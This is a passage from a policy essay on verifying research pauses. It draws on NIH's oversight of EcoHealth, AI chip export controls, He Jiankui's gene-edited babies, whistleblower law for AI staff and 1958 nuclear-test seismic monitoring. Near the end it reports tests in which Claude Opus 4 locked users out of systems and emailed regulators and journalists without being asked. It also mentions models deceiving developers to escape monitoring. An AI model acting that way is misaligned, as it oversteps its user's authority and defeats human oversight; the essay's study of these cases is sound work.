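| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Growth more than 1 log above the parent virus that formed the hybrid's backbone | Stop all experiments with the hybrid, and send the data to NIH and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee |
| May 2017 | Nothing: NIH left the condition out by mistake | |
| June 2018 | Growth more than 1 log above "wild type strains" | Notify NIH immediately; further work might need review |
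| July 2019 | Nothing: NIH judged that the newly proposed work fell outside the rules | |

EcoHealth's progress report for the year to May 2019 was due that September, but it did not arrive until 3 August 2021. NIH's rules required staff to follow up on a late report within 30 days. Nobody did so until July 2021, even though NIH had cancelled, restored and suspended the grant in the meantime. EcoHealth said that NIH's online system had locked it out, but NIH's logs showed no lockout and recorded EcoHealth using the system on 72 days over those two years.

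One figure in the late report seemed to show a hybrid growing more than ten times as well as it should have. NIH concluded that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, replied that he had already described the same experiment in his previous report, in April 2018. NIH's experts compared the two descriptions and thought there had more likely been two experiments. Democratic staff on a congressional inquiry found that both reports arguably showed growth above the limit. If so, NIH had a warning in its files from 2018. Daszak's explanation would also place the results in the year ending in May 2018, when NIH had mistakenly left the condition out of the award notice, though HHS holds that the condition still applied.

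The laboratory notebooks would probably have settled the matter. NIH asked for them in November 2021, but EcoHealth had no copies and forwarded the letter to Wuhan. NIH asked again in January 2022 and by October 2024 still had not received them. In the UCSF case, a notebook also contained the answer, but an American court could obtain it, whereas NIH could only ask EcoHealth to request the notebooks from Wuhan.

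Auditors blamed both the funder and the recipient in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). NIH had failed to follow up on the overdue report and had never explained how, or how fast, EcoHealth should give "immediate" notice. EcoHealth had filed the report late, had not obtained the Wuhan records, and had charged NIH $89,171 in costs the rules did not allow, such as staff bonuses. The auditors did not judge the science or address where the Covid-19 virus came from.

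For anyone designing a verification scheme, the auditors' most useful finding is that the Wuhan institute cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring before the pandemic. EcoHealth's staff met the institute's scientists in person at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019. The cooperation stopped after the pandemic began. The auditors noted that EcoHealth's agreements allowed it to examine its partners' records, while NIH complained that the Wuhan agreement lacked a required clause on access. A better clause would probably have made little difference, because neither EcoHealth nor the US government could enforce it in China.

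The penalties came late and fell unevenly. NIH ended the Wuhan subaward in August 2022. In September 2023 HHS debarred the institute, barring it from US government grants and contracts for ten years. The institute did not contest this. HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024 and then debarred it for five years, until 14 May 2029, according to HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025). HHS also debarred Daszak for five years, as the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) announced. Debarment was severe for EcoHealth, which relied largely on government money, even though it did not have the notebooks. It did less harm to the Wuhan institute, which has the Chinese state behind it and had already lost its American funding.

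### People who don't need the money

A funder that cuts off a grant recipient has nothing left to threaten them with and stops receiving their reports. The Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1988 that the US government had put itself in this position across a whole field by refusing to fund research on in vitro fertilisation.

Cook-Deegan shows how little outsiders could learn about private clinics' work by 1997. A national ethics board had reliable information that a woman was pregnant after an egg procedure designed to prevent mitochondrial disease. Cook-Deegan was advising a presidential commission on such questions, yet he could not find out whether the pregnancy was even in the United States. He also mentions a scientist whose embryo research may have overlapped with federally funded work. When the overlap came to light, the government cut off the scientist's federal money without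 publicly establishing whether he had broken a rule. It had nothing similar to withhold from the clinic.

Private companies were also exempt from the recombinant DNA guidelines, and Boyer's laboratory had used this exemption for its Genentech work. But according to Cook-Deegan, companies generally chose to follow the rules, out of the same fears of the hazard and of scandal that restrained academic biologists. Congress was considering two bills in March 1977, and fourteen more followed over the next few years, so a company that ignored the voluntary rules risked getting compulsory ones. Complying also became easier as NIH relaxed the guidelines.

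It is hard to know how well private companies complied, because NIH had no grants through which to question them and saw only what they chose to submit. If the threat of legislation motivated them, their voluntary compliance may also have depended on Congress's continued interest.

### What an AI company can't do without

Leading AI companies, like Genentech and unlike Cline, don't depend on government grants. Investors and customers pay for their research, so the companies would keep training models even if the US government withdrew every AI grant. Universities would suffer, but they don't train frontier models.

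The supply of advanced AI chips, by contrast, depends on a few companies. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A government that controls one of these steps can stop deliveries to almost anyone. American export rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

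A supplier can't easily take back what it has already delivered. A chip works for years after the sale, much as Cohen's plasmid kept working after he mailed it. But the owner of a data centre can cut off rented computing power the same day by closing the customer's account. A company can lose access to customers just as fast, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, which in American law can treat showing a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company said it could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for every customer.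 ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the order to cybersecurity concerns. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Anthropic began to restore access on 1 July.

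NIH took eighteen months to penalise Cline, whereas this order removed two products from the market almost at once, and any customer could see whether Anthropic was obeying it. Commerce could also offer to end the ban in return for cooperation. But the order was poorly targeted for enforcing a slowdown, because it stopped sales without stopping Anthropic's American staff from using the models, so research on their successors could continue. A company that had secretly trained a new model for its own research would have no sales of that model to lose. A government could still threaten the company's other products, just as NIH took away Cline's mouse grant.

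### The November rule on remote access

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gives this as the reason for a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

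Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains the rule. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. "Knowledge" in American export law includes deliberately avoiding the facts, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

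"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip since 2022, is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a Chinese company that rented all 760 would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Splitting the training run between several sites wouldn't avoid the limit, because the rule adds up data centres that are networked to work as one. But the company could rent a few hundred chips in each of several places for separate small experiments, and better training methods often come from such experiments.

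The rule requires chip sellers and data centres to identify their customers and the customers' owners. This information would help anyone verifying a slowdown, but it doesn't show what the customers are computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report when a foreign customer trains a large model that might be misused. Licences could require similar reports, and could also require data centres to keep records of their largest jobs and show them to an inspector. NIH's experience suggests that such conditions should specify what to measure and how soon to report it, and that someone should check that the reports arrive.

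Even a much stricter export rule would miss the companies that matter most at present, because it doesn't stop American developers from buying as many chips as they like for data centres in the United States. The rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China, but it exempts qualifying companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction. The United States would need a different law to slow down its own companies. Export licensing also doesn't stop developers from using chips they already own, and smugglers evade it.

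Finished models are another gap. The same rule formally abolished an export control category for model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. The government had created the category in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would not enforce it. The June order against Anthropic shows that officials can still restrict a particular model, but only once they know about it and while the developer is within their reach.

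### Why a rival might build its own

The November rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from getting American computing power, whether or not they have agreed to any limits. It may well slow them down, but it also gives them a strong reason to find chips that the US government can't cut off. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, already sells its own AI chips.

Something similar happened with satellites after 1999, when the United States began to treat commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes. This effectively kept American parts off Chinese rockets. A French manufacturer then designed satellites intended to contain no controlled American parts, and China launched several of them. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than satellite parts, so an American lead in chips could last for years. But if China came to rely on its own factories, the United States would lose the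 sales and licensing records that now help it estimate how much computing power Chinese companies have. As with private fertility clinics, it would have less influence over the work and less information about it.

The United States should refuse to supply China with AI chips or computing time if it wants to delay China's progress. If it wants to verify a joint slowdown, it would do better to keep selling them on condition that the buyer reports how it uses them, since the buyer then has something to lose by cheating. The Wuhan institute, for example, gave EcoHealth access during the years when it was receiving grant money.

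China might not accept such terms from a competitor. If the United States could cut off China's supply of chips and China had no comparable leverage, American companies could break the agreement at little risk. China does have some leverage, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in electronics and chipmaking machines. It restricted exports of several of them in 2025. But a rare earth shortage would take months to affect an American AI company, while a data centre operator can cut off a Chinese customer in an afternoon.

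## Registries and informants: germline editing and AI whistleblowers

Governments can restrict AI chips because few companies make them, but embryo editing has no comparable point of control. CRISPR, a molecular tool that scientists program to cut DNA at a chosen place, is cheap, and many laboratories can use it. Finding out whether scientists are editing embryos for pregnancy therefore depends on the scientists registering their work in advance and on people around them being willing to report it. Both failed in 2017 and 2018, when a Chinese scientist edited embryos that became three children. Dozens of people outside his team knew or suspected what he was doing, but the public learned of it from a reporter.

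### What the 2015 summit asked for

In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The twelve organisers included Paul Berg and David Baltimore from the recombinant DNA pause. Their statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), supported laboratory research on embryos as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The organisers thought it would be "irresponsible to proceed" to pregnancies until scientists had settled whether the method was safe and effective, and until there was "broad societal consensus" about the particular use. Even then, a regulator would have to oversee the work.

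None of this was binding, as the organisers had no power over governments or laboratories. They acknowledged that each nation had the final say over what happened on its territory. They did not ask scientists to sign a pledge or report their work, and they avoided the word "moratorium", although a group of biologists and ethicists had called for one that April. No one was responsible for deciding when society had reached a consensus. Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues had already objected, in an essay on the website of the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, that a moratorium without continuing public debate leaves such questions to a small group of experts.

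That left national rules, and China's were weak. A 2003 ministry guidance told fertility clinics not to use edited embryos for pregnancy, but MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) notes that it may not have had the force of law. In early 2017 a committee of the US academies made the international position less clear by concluding that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019) reports that when a member of the committee later asked the Chinese scientist whether he understood these principles, he told her that he had complied with all of them.

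### Seventeen months in Shenzhen

The scientist was He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, who also ran a gene-sequencing company. He planned to disable a gene called CCR5 in embryos. HIV uses the protein made from this gene to enter immune cells, so a child with no working copy would be highly resistant to the virus. His team recruited couples in which the man had HIV. The medical case was poor, because washing the sperm already prevented the father from infecting the child.

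In January 2017 He Jiankui told a small meeting in California that creating gene-edited people would be "extremely irresponsible" until scientists had solved the safety problems. Five weeks later he applied for ethics approval to do it. The first couples came to discuss their consent forms on 10 June 2017. By April 2018 one woman was pregnant, and she gave birth to twin girls in October or early November. Of the eight couples who took part, one dropped out and five did not conceive. The other couple had the third gene-edited child in 2019.

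The ethics committee of HarMoniCare, a Shenzhen hospital, should have been the first obstacle. The application carried seven signatures, including that of the committee's chairman, a hospital administrator who had once been a director of He Jiankui's company. After the story broke, the hospital said it suspected forgery and that the committee had never met to discuss the trial. BioEdge's *He Jiankui fired, accused of forging ethics review* adds that the committee was not registered with the city's health authorities. A call to those authorities would have raised doubts about the approval, but the people who heard about it had no routine reason to call.

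The fertility clinic's blood tests were another check, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. The team evaded it by substituting healthy people's results for the volunteers', according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019). The university might also have noticed the trial, since the paperwork named it as the source of funds or materials. But investigators found that He Jiankui had organised the money himself, and the university said it had not known about the trial.

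China's clinical trial registry required scientists to register a trial before recruiting anyone. He Jiankui applied only in the autumn of 2018, more than a year late. Sixth Tone's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment* reports that registry staff told him on 8 November that the trial did not meet their requirements. He never answered their questions about the ethics review, the consent process and the funding. The staff seem to have treated the application as an incomplete form rather than as evidence of a forbidden experiment. The listing was still online when a reporter found it, and the national health commission said afterwards that it had not known about the trial.

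### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, a public relations specialist who worked for He Jiankui, later listed about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. They included investors, a Chinese geneticist who sat in on the first consent meeting and, according to two people, a deputy mayor in Shenzhen. Cohen's article and the Associated Press' *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) give the fullest accounts of the Americans.

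| Scientist | What he knew | What he did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stephen Quake, Stanford, a former supervisor | The plan, early on; the pregnancy, in April 2018 | Advised against it and urged proper ethics review; answered the news with "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" |
| William Hurlbut, Stanford, an ethicist | The plan; by late October 2018 he suspected that an edited embryo had been implanted | Talked with him for many hours about when gene editing might be appropriate, and tried to dissuade him |
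| Matthew Porteus, Stanford, a children's cancer doctor | In early 2018, that an ethics board had approved the plan | Rebuked him, told him to consult senior Chinese colleagues, and assumed that he would stop |
| Craig Mello, University of Massachusetts, an adviser to the company | The pregnancy | Objected by email and asked not to hear any more |
| Michael Deem, Rice University, his doctoral supervisor | The trial itself; he attended the first consent meeting | Told reporters that he had taken part, and defended the work |

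Stanford investigated its three scientists and cleared them. *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) reports that Mello remained an adviser to the company after objecting. Deem's lawyers later denied that he had met anyone whose embryos the team edited. *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* (Williams) describes a report that Deem regularly received data from the trial, and his lawyers deny that too.

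None of the five is known to have alerted a Chinese authority. Kofler (2019) notes in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* that those who have spoken publicly cite uncertainty about He Jiankui's intentions. That is a reasonable defence for Porteus, who heard of a plan and thought he had talked He Jiankui out of it, but not for those who learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. A report then would have come too late to prevent the twins' conception but might have prevented the third child's.

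If each of the sixty had had an independent 5 per cent chance of telling the authorities, there would have been a 95 per cent chance that at least one did (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But their decisions weren't independent, because most had heard the secret from the same man, who asked them to keep it, and each could suppose that somebody closer to the work would act. It was also unclear whom to tell. In 1980, rumours about Martin Cline reached an official at the NIH, which funded his university, but no American agency had comparable power over a laboratory in Shenzhen.

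### How the story came out

He Jiankui wanted to publish a paper and give the news to the Associated Press at the same time. AP reporter Marilynn Marchione already had the manuscript and had asked three geneticists to check it. According to the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing's *Science or science fiction?*, her editor worried until very late that the news was a hoax.

Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review found the registry entry, which came with data from genetic tests on fetuses as old as 24 weeks. He was the first to report the experiment, on 25 November 2018, two days before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong. The Associated Press reported the twins' birth within hours. The late registration exposed the experiment only because a reporter read it and understood what it meant.

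Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui on 30 December 2019 to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000). One colleague received two years and another a suspended sentence of 18 months. The court convicted them of practising medicine illegally, because China did not yet have a specific crime of implanting an edited embryo.

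### Calls for a moratorium, and the law

In March 2019 Eric Lander, then head of the Broad Institute, and 17 others called on governments to pledge not to allow germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, took part in an international assessment and had broad support at home. The group also wanted scientists to promise to report any unsanctioned work they learned of. The Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* quotes a Spanish researcher who noticed that none of the scientists who had known about He Jiankui's experiment had signed.

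*New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) reports the reactions. Francis Collins of NIH endorsed the idea and Berg signed the call, but Baltimore called such a ban "draconian". Helen O'Neill, a geneticist in London, pointed out that many countries already had laws against the practice. Jin-Soo Kim, a geneticist in Seoul, thought a thorough investigation and punishment would deter people better. Lander accepted that the pledge would be voluntary, with "international opprobrium" as its only sanction.

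He Jiankui, who was ready to forge an ethics certificate, would probably have ignored a moratorium too, but the people around him might have respected one. If Porteus and Mello had signed a promise to report unsanctioned work, they would have had less reason to doubt that reporting was their responsibility.

O'Neill was largely right about the law. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, 70 countries outright prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five more prohibited it with possible exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. That leaves 31 that were silent or unclear. Rules on editing embryos purely for laboratory research were much looser.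 Eleven countries allowed it, 23 prohibited it (four with exceptions), and 56 had no policy on it.

These counts cover written policies, both guidelines and statutes. China's written prohibition did not stop the experiment in 2018. In March 2021, China made implanting an edited human embryo a crime, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. In 2023, it required institutions to record medical research in a national database. The Hastings Center criticises this rule because nobody has to review or approve what a scientist enters, and no authority had reviewed He Jiankui's entry either.

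### What anyone can verify with a voluntary registry

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched a registry of human genome editing trials in August 2019. It collects entries from existing trial registries, and WHO's *Human Genome Editing (HGE) Registry* disclaims responsibility for their accuracy. By 2021 it focused on trials of edits to body cells, which patients do not pass on to their children. In WHO's *Human Genome Editing* (2021), an expert committee advised including germline trials if a country ever approved one. The registry would therefore not cover forbidden trials. The committee also wanted proof of ethics approval before a trial could be listed, but a forged certificate might pass unless somebody contacted the hospital.

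An empty registry can't show that nobody is editing embryos. Medical Xpress' *UN calls for global database of human gene editing research* (2021) reports that the committee admitted publicity wouldn't necessarily stop unprincipled scientists. A registry can even help them, as the committee showed by describing clinics that had listed unproven stem-cell treatments as clinical trials, which made them look legitimate to desperate patients.

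A registry is more useful to someone who already has other evidence. An inspector who finds a laboratory editing embryos may struggle to prove what it intends to do with them, but can check in minutes whether it declared the work. Entries are also dated, which exposes late registration. He Jiankui's listing gave March 2017 as the start of the trial, long before he registered it. Other institutions can also ask for a registration number before they cooperate. According to The Transmitter's *Prominent scientists call for ban on human gene editing*, the WHO committee wanted funders to require registration and journals to refuse unregistered studies. Funders can act before an experiment begins, whereas journals usually see the results after it ends. Fertility clinics would be better placed than either, because an embryo can't become a child without a clinic's help.

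The committee also asked WHO to lead work on a confidential channel for reporting suspected breaches. At first WHO would receive the reports and pass each one to a body that could investigate, such as a national regulator. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) had made a similar proposal the year before. Such a channel would have given Mello somewhere to send the email he received. But WHO can't enter a laboratory, so a report might not be investigated if the country's government approved of the work or wanted to avoid embarrassment. The committee conceded that there was little willingness to create new mechanisms, partly because of a lack of money.

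### Those who said what they wanted to do

Denis Rebrikov, a geneticist at Russia's largest state-run fertility clinic, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too. He first planned to disable CCR5, then proposed correcting a gene that causes inherited deafness. He told reporters about his plans and said he would seek permission, so nobody needed an informant. *WHO Commends Russian Response to Proposed Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Brennan, 2019) reports that Russia's health ministry called any such use "premature" that October. Medical Xpress adds that scientists in Ukraine and Turkey also came under pressure not to proceed. Openness makes this kind of pressure possible, but other scientists also learn from it that asking for permission leads to a refusal.

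Clinics can move to wherever the rules are weakest. John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, went to Mexico to create a baby with a donor's mitochondria, which American rules did not allow. In 2018 he and He Jiankui discussed opening a clinic together in China, although Zhang says he had nothing to do with the edited babies. He Jiankui had earlier looked for investors in "genetic medical tourism", with Thailand as one possible base. The WHO committee said embryo editing research should take place only in countries with rules and oversight for it. For this to work, every country would have to enforce it, including those that hope to profit from the clinics.

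In 2025 American investors backed at least two companies, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, that aim to prevent inherited disease by editing embryos. Preventive raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Both companies said they would start with laboratory research. Since December 2015, Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked at the United Arab Emirates as a possible place to work.

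Three organisations for cell and gene therapy, one of them an industry group, called in May 2025 for a ten-year international moratorium on germline editing. The moratorium would be voluntary, like those proposed in 2015 and 2019. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) found that no country had approved germline editing. In late 2026, restraint still depends on national rules and professional disapproval, and there is no worldwide treaty.

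The new companies would be harder for an informant to expose than He Jiankui was. An employee might spend years on lawful embryo experiments in an American laboratory, while the step that breaks the pause, placing an embryo in a womb, could happen in another country at a clinic whose staff the employee had never met.

### What an AI employee may lawfully report

Suppose an AI company has promised to wait 14 days before using each new model for research, and an engineer sees colleagues using one on the third day. If she works in California, her legal position depends mainly on SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026.

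The law's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the training software might not qualify. An employee who does qualify must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Using a model eleven days early would probably not meet either condition.

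Companies could change this fairly easily. SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. If a company wrote its waiting period into its framework, skipping the wait would arguably break the law. A qualifying employee could then report it with protection against retaliation, and the attorney general could sue. California's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, would probably protect the engineer too.

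A whistleblower's legal protection would still depend on whom she told. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to a journalist or to a competitor that is complying with the agreement. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

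European law is broader. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. They protect employees, contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances people who go public, such as when authorities have failed to act within the time limit or the danger is imminent. The EU's AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. But the AI Act doesn't limit the pace of AI development, so breaking a voluntary slowdown would not in itself breach the Act. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI employees and contractors nationwide who warn of serious dangers or report violations of federal law.

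Incident reporting laws have a similar gap. Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include injuries caused by losing control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. In Europe, developers that follow the official code of practice report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. A training run that starts too early hurts nobody at the time, so it isn't an incident under either system. California also keeps the reports confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries, so competitors couldn't use them to find out who had cheated. Parties to a slowdown would need their own list of reportable events, such as the first use of a new model in research, and an agreement on who receives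 the reports.

### What employees have disclosed so far

The best AI parallel to a broken pause comes from Microsoft and OpenAI, which had a joint board to review new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it after the article appeared. The public learned of the breach roughly a year and a half after it happened, about as long as He Jiankui kept his work secret after the first consent meeting.

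OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose a lot of money. After the news site Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI dropped it and said it would not take anyone's shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, lost his job that spring. OpenAI said he had leaked information, while he said the document in question was harmless and that a memo he had sent the board about poor security had contributed to his dismissal.

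In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of AI's dangers were not illegal. SB 53 addresses part of this complaint. Far more employees signed the 2026 petition on pacing AI development, but signing a petition is much safer than revealing a company's secrets.

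AI employees may also find it harder to recognise a breach. A technician who injects CRISPR into a human embryo knows she is editing it, and a doctor who transfers an embryo knows that a pregnancy may follow. An AI engineer may see only that a large job with a code name is running on thousands of chips. Whether the job breaks an agreement could depend on which model generated the training data, or on the total computation used, including by other teams.

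An AI engineer who suspects a violation may find it easier to prove than someone who suspects germline editing. Almost a year after the birth of the gene-edited twins was announced, reporters still had no independent proof that they existed, because a DNA test would have meant identifying the family. Computer logs record the time, the model and the number of chips, and anyone with access can copy them, but an engineer who does so without permission risks being fired and sued. American trade secret law protects people who give secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and breaking a voluntary slowdown may not be one. An embedded evaluator would remove much of this risk, because the engineer could pass on a job number and a date instead of copying the logs, and the evaluator could look up the rest.

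### When AI systems do the work

Using AI agents in place of staff leaves fewer people who could report a breach. If agents cut a project's staff from sixty to six, and each person has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting a breach, the chance that anyone does falls from 95 to 26 per cent. The real drop could be larger, because a company that meant to cheat would choose six people who were unlikely to report it. The remaining staff might also not know about the breach if an agent started the forbidden experiment while carrying out a general instruction to improve the next model.

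AI agents could become informants too. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which its model Claude Opus 4 had access to email, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user, and instructions to act boldly. The model sometimes locked the user out of computer systems or emailed regulators and journalists. Anthropic had not intended this behaviour and warned that the model might act on misleading information. A competitor could exploit that by planting false documents where an agent would find them. In a slowdown, it would be safer for agents to report suspected breaches to an embedded evaluator, who could check them before anyone outside heard. The evaluator would first have to confirm that the company had not trained its agents to withhold such reports.

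## Measuring the activity from outside: nuclear tests, banned gases and computing power

Registries and informants work only if people tell the truth. Some activities also leave physical traces, which remote verification measures from a distance, without the other side's permission. The nuclear powers used it to monitor one another's tests, and it exposed a large breach of the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A big AI training run also leaves a trace because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity. But as chips and training methods improve, training a model to a given capability requires less of both and leaves a smaller trace.

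### The network proposed in 1958

On 1 July 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They soon agreed about explosions above ground. The CIA's *Policing A Nuclear Test Ban* records that they expected listening posts to measure and locate a one-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT) at heights of up to 30 or perhaps 50 km. Tests at sea would be easy to detect because sound travels so far in water. The same document adds that ground posts and aircraft would collect radioactive debris. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical negotiations, says the aircraft would belong to the country they flew over and carry observers from every party.

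Underground tests were much harder to detect, because deep rock traps the debris and leaves only seismic waves to measure. The experts had data from just one fully contained underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier from no more than 400 km away. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to 3,700 km, based on a recording from Alaska. But that recording showed many other signals of about the same size on the same day. Around ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's, so analysts have to match signals from several stations to locate the source of any one.

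Monitors also have to tell explosions from earthquakes. In 1958 the only accepted method used the P-wave, the first seismic wave to arrive. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so its P-wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, pushing towards some stations and pulling away from others. A clear downward movement at even one station therefore rules out an explosion, but a network with few stations might miss it. Western delegates pointed out that station staff could reverse a recording by switching a few wires, so they didn't want to depend on stations run by the country under suspicion.

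| Proposal | Land stations | What it was meant to achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet | 100–110 | Detect atmospheric tests by sound, and leave underground tests to existing earthquake stations |
| American | About 650 | Identify 90 per cent of underground events equivalent to one kiloton or more |
| British | 160–170, plus ten ships | Identify 90 per cent of underground events equivalent to five kilotons or more |

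The conference recommended a system based on the British plan. Under that system, between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year could still be mistaken for five-kiloton explosions. Inspectors would have to visit the sites, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* reported that each search could cover 40 to 80 square miles. The system was still a great improvement on the existing American one, which could detect underground explosions of ten kilotons or more but not identify them as nuclear, according to *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*.

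### How the estimates went wrong

The nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating a treaty. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that explosions in Nevada three months earlier seemed to have produced weaker seismic waves than expected, so many more earthquakes would resemble an explosion of a given size. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was clear that the correct number for those two countries was about zero.

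One source of error was the formula for converting an explosion's yield (Y, in kilotons) into a seismic magnitude (m). Romney apparently used one based on the few Nevada tests:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) × log₁₀ Y

By this formula, magnitude 4.75 corresponds to about 19 kilotons. At the site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing, the relation turned out to be:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

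In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed treaties that would have banned underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. American officials thought this limit would let the Soviet Union test bombs of almost 20 kilotons. At the main Soviet test site, however, that magnitude corresponds to only 2.5 kilotons, because seismic waves lose less energy as they travel out of that region.

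A less encouraging surprise came in December 1961, when the United States exploded a three-kiloton device in a salt formation in New Mexico. Its signals were stronger than those of a five-kiloton test in Nevada, but seismologists calculated that they came from 130 km underground, when the real depth was about 350 metres. The Soviet Union had proposed exempting anything deeper than 60 km from inspection, and under that rule the test would have passed as an earthquake.

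In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where tests were easy to detect, but not underground. The treaty didn't mention verification, since each side could use its own instruments to check for violations. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

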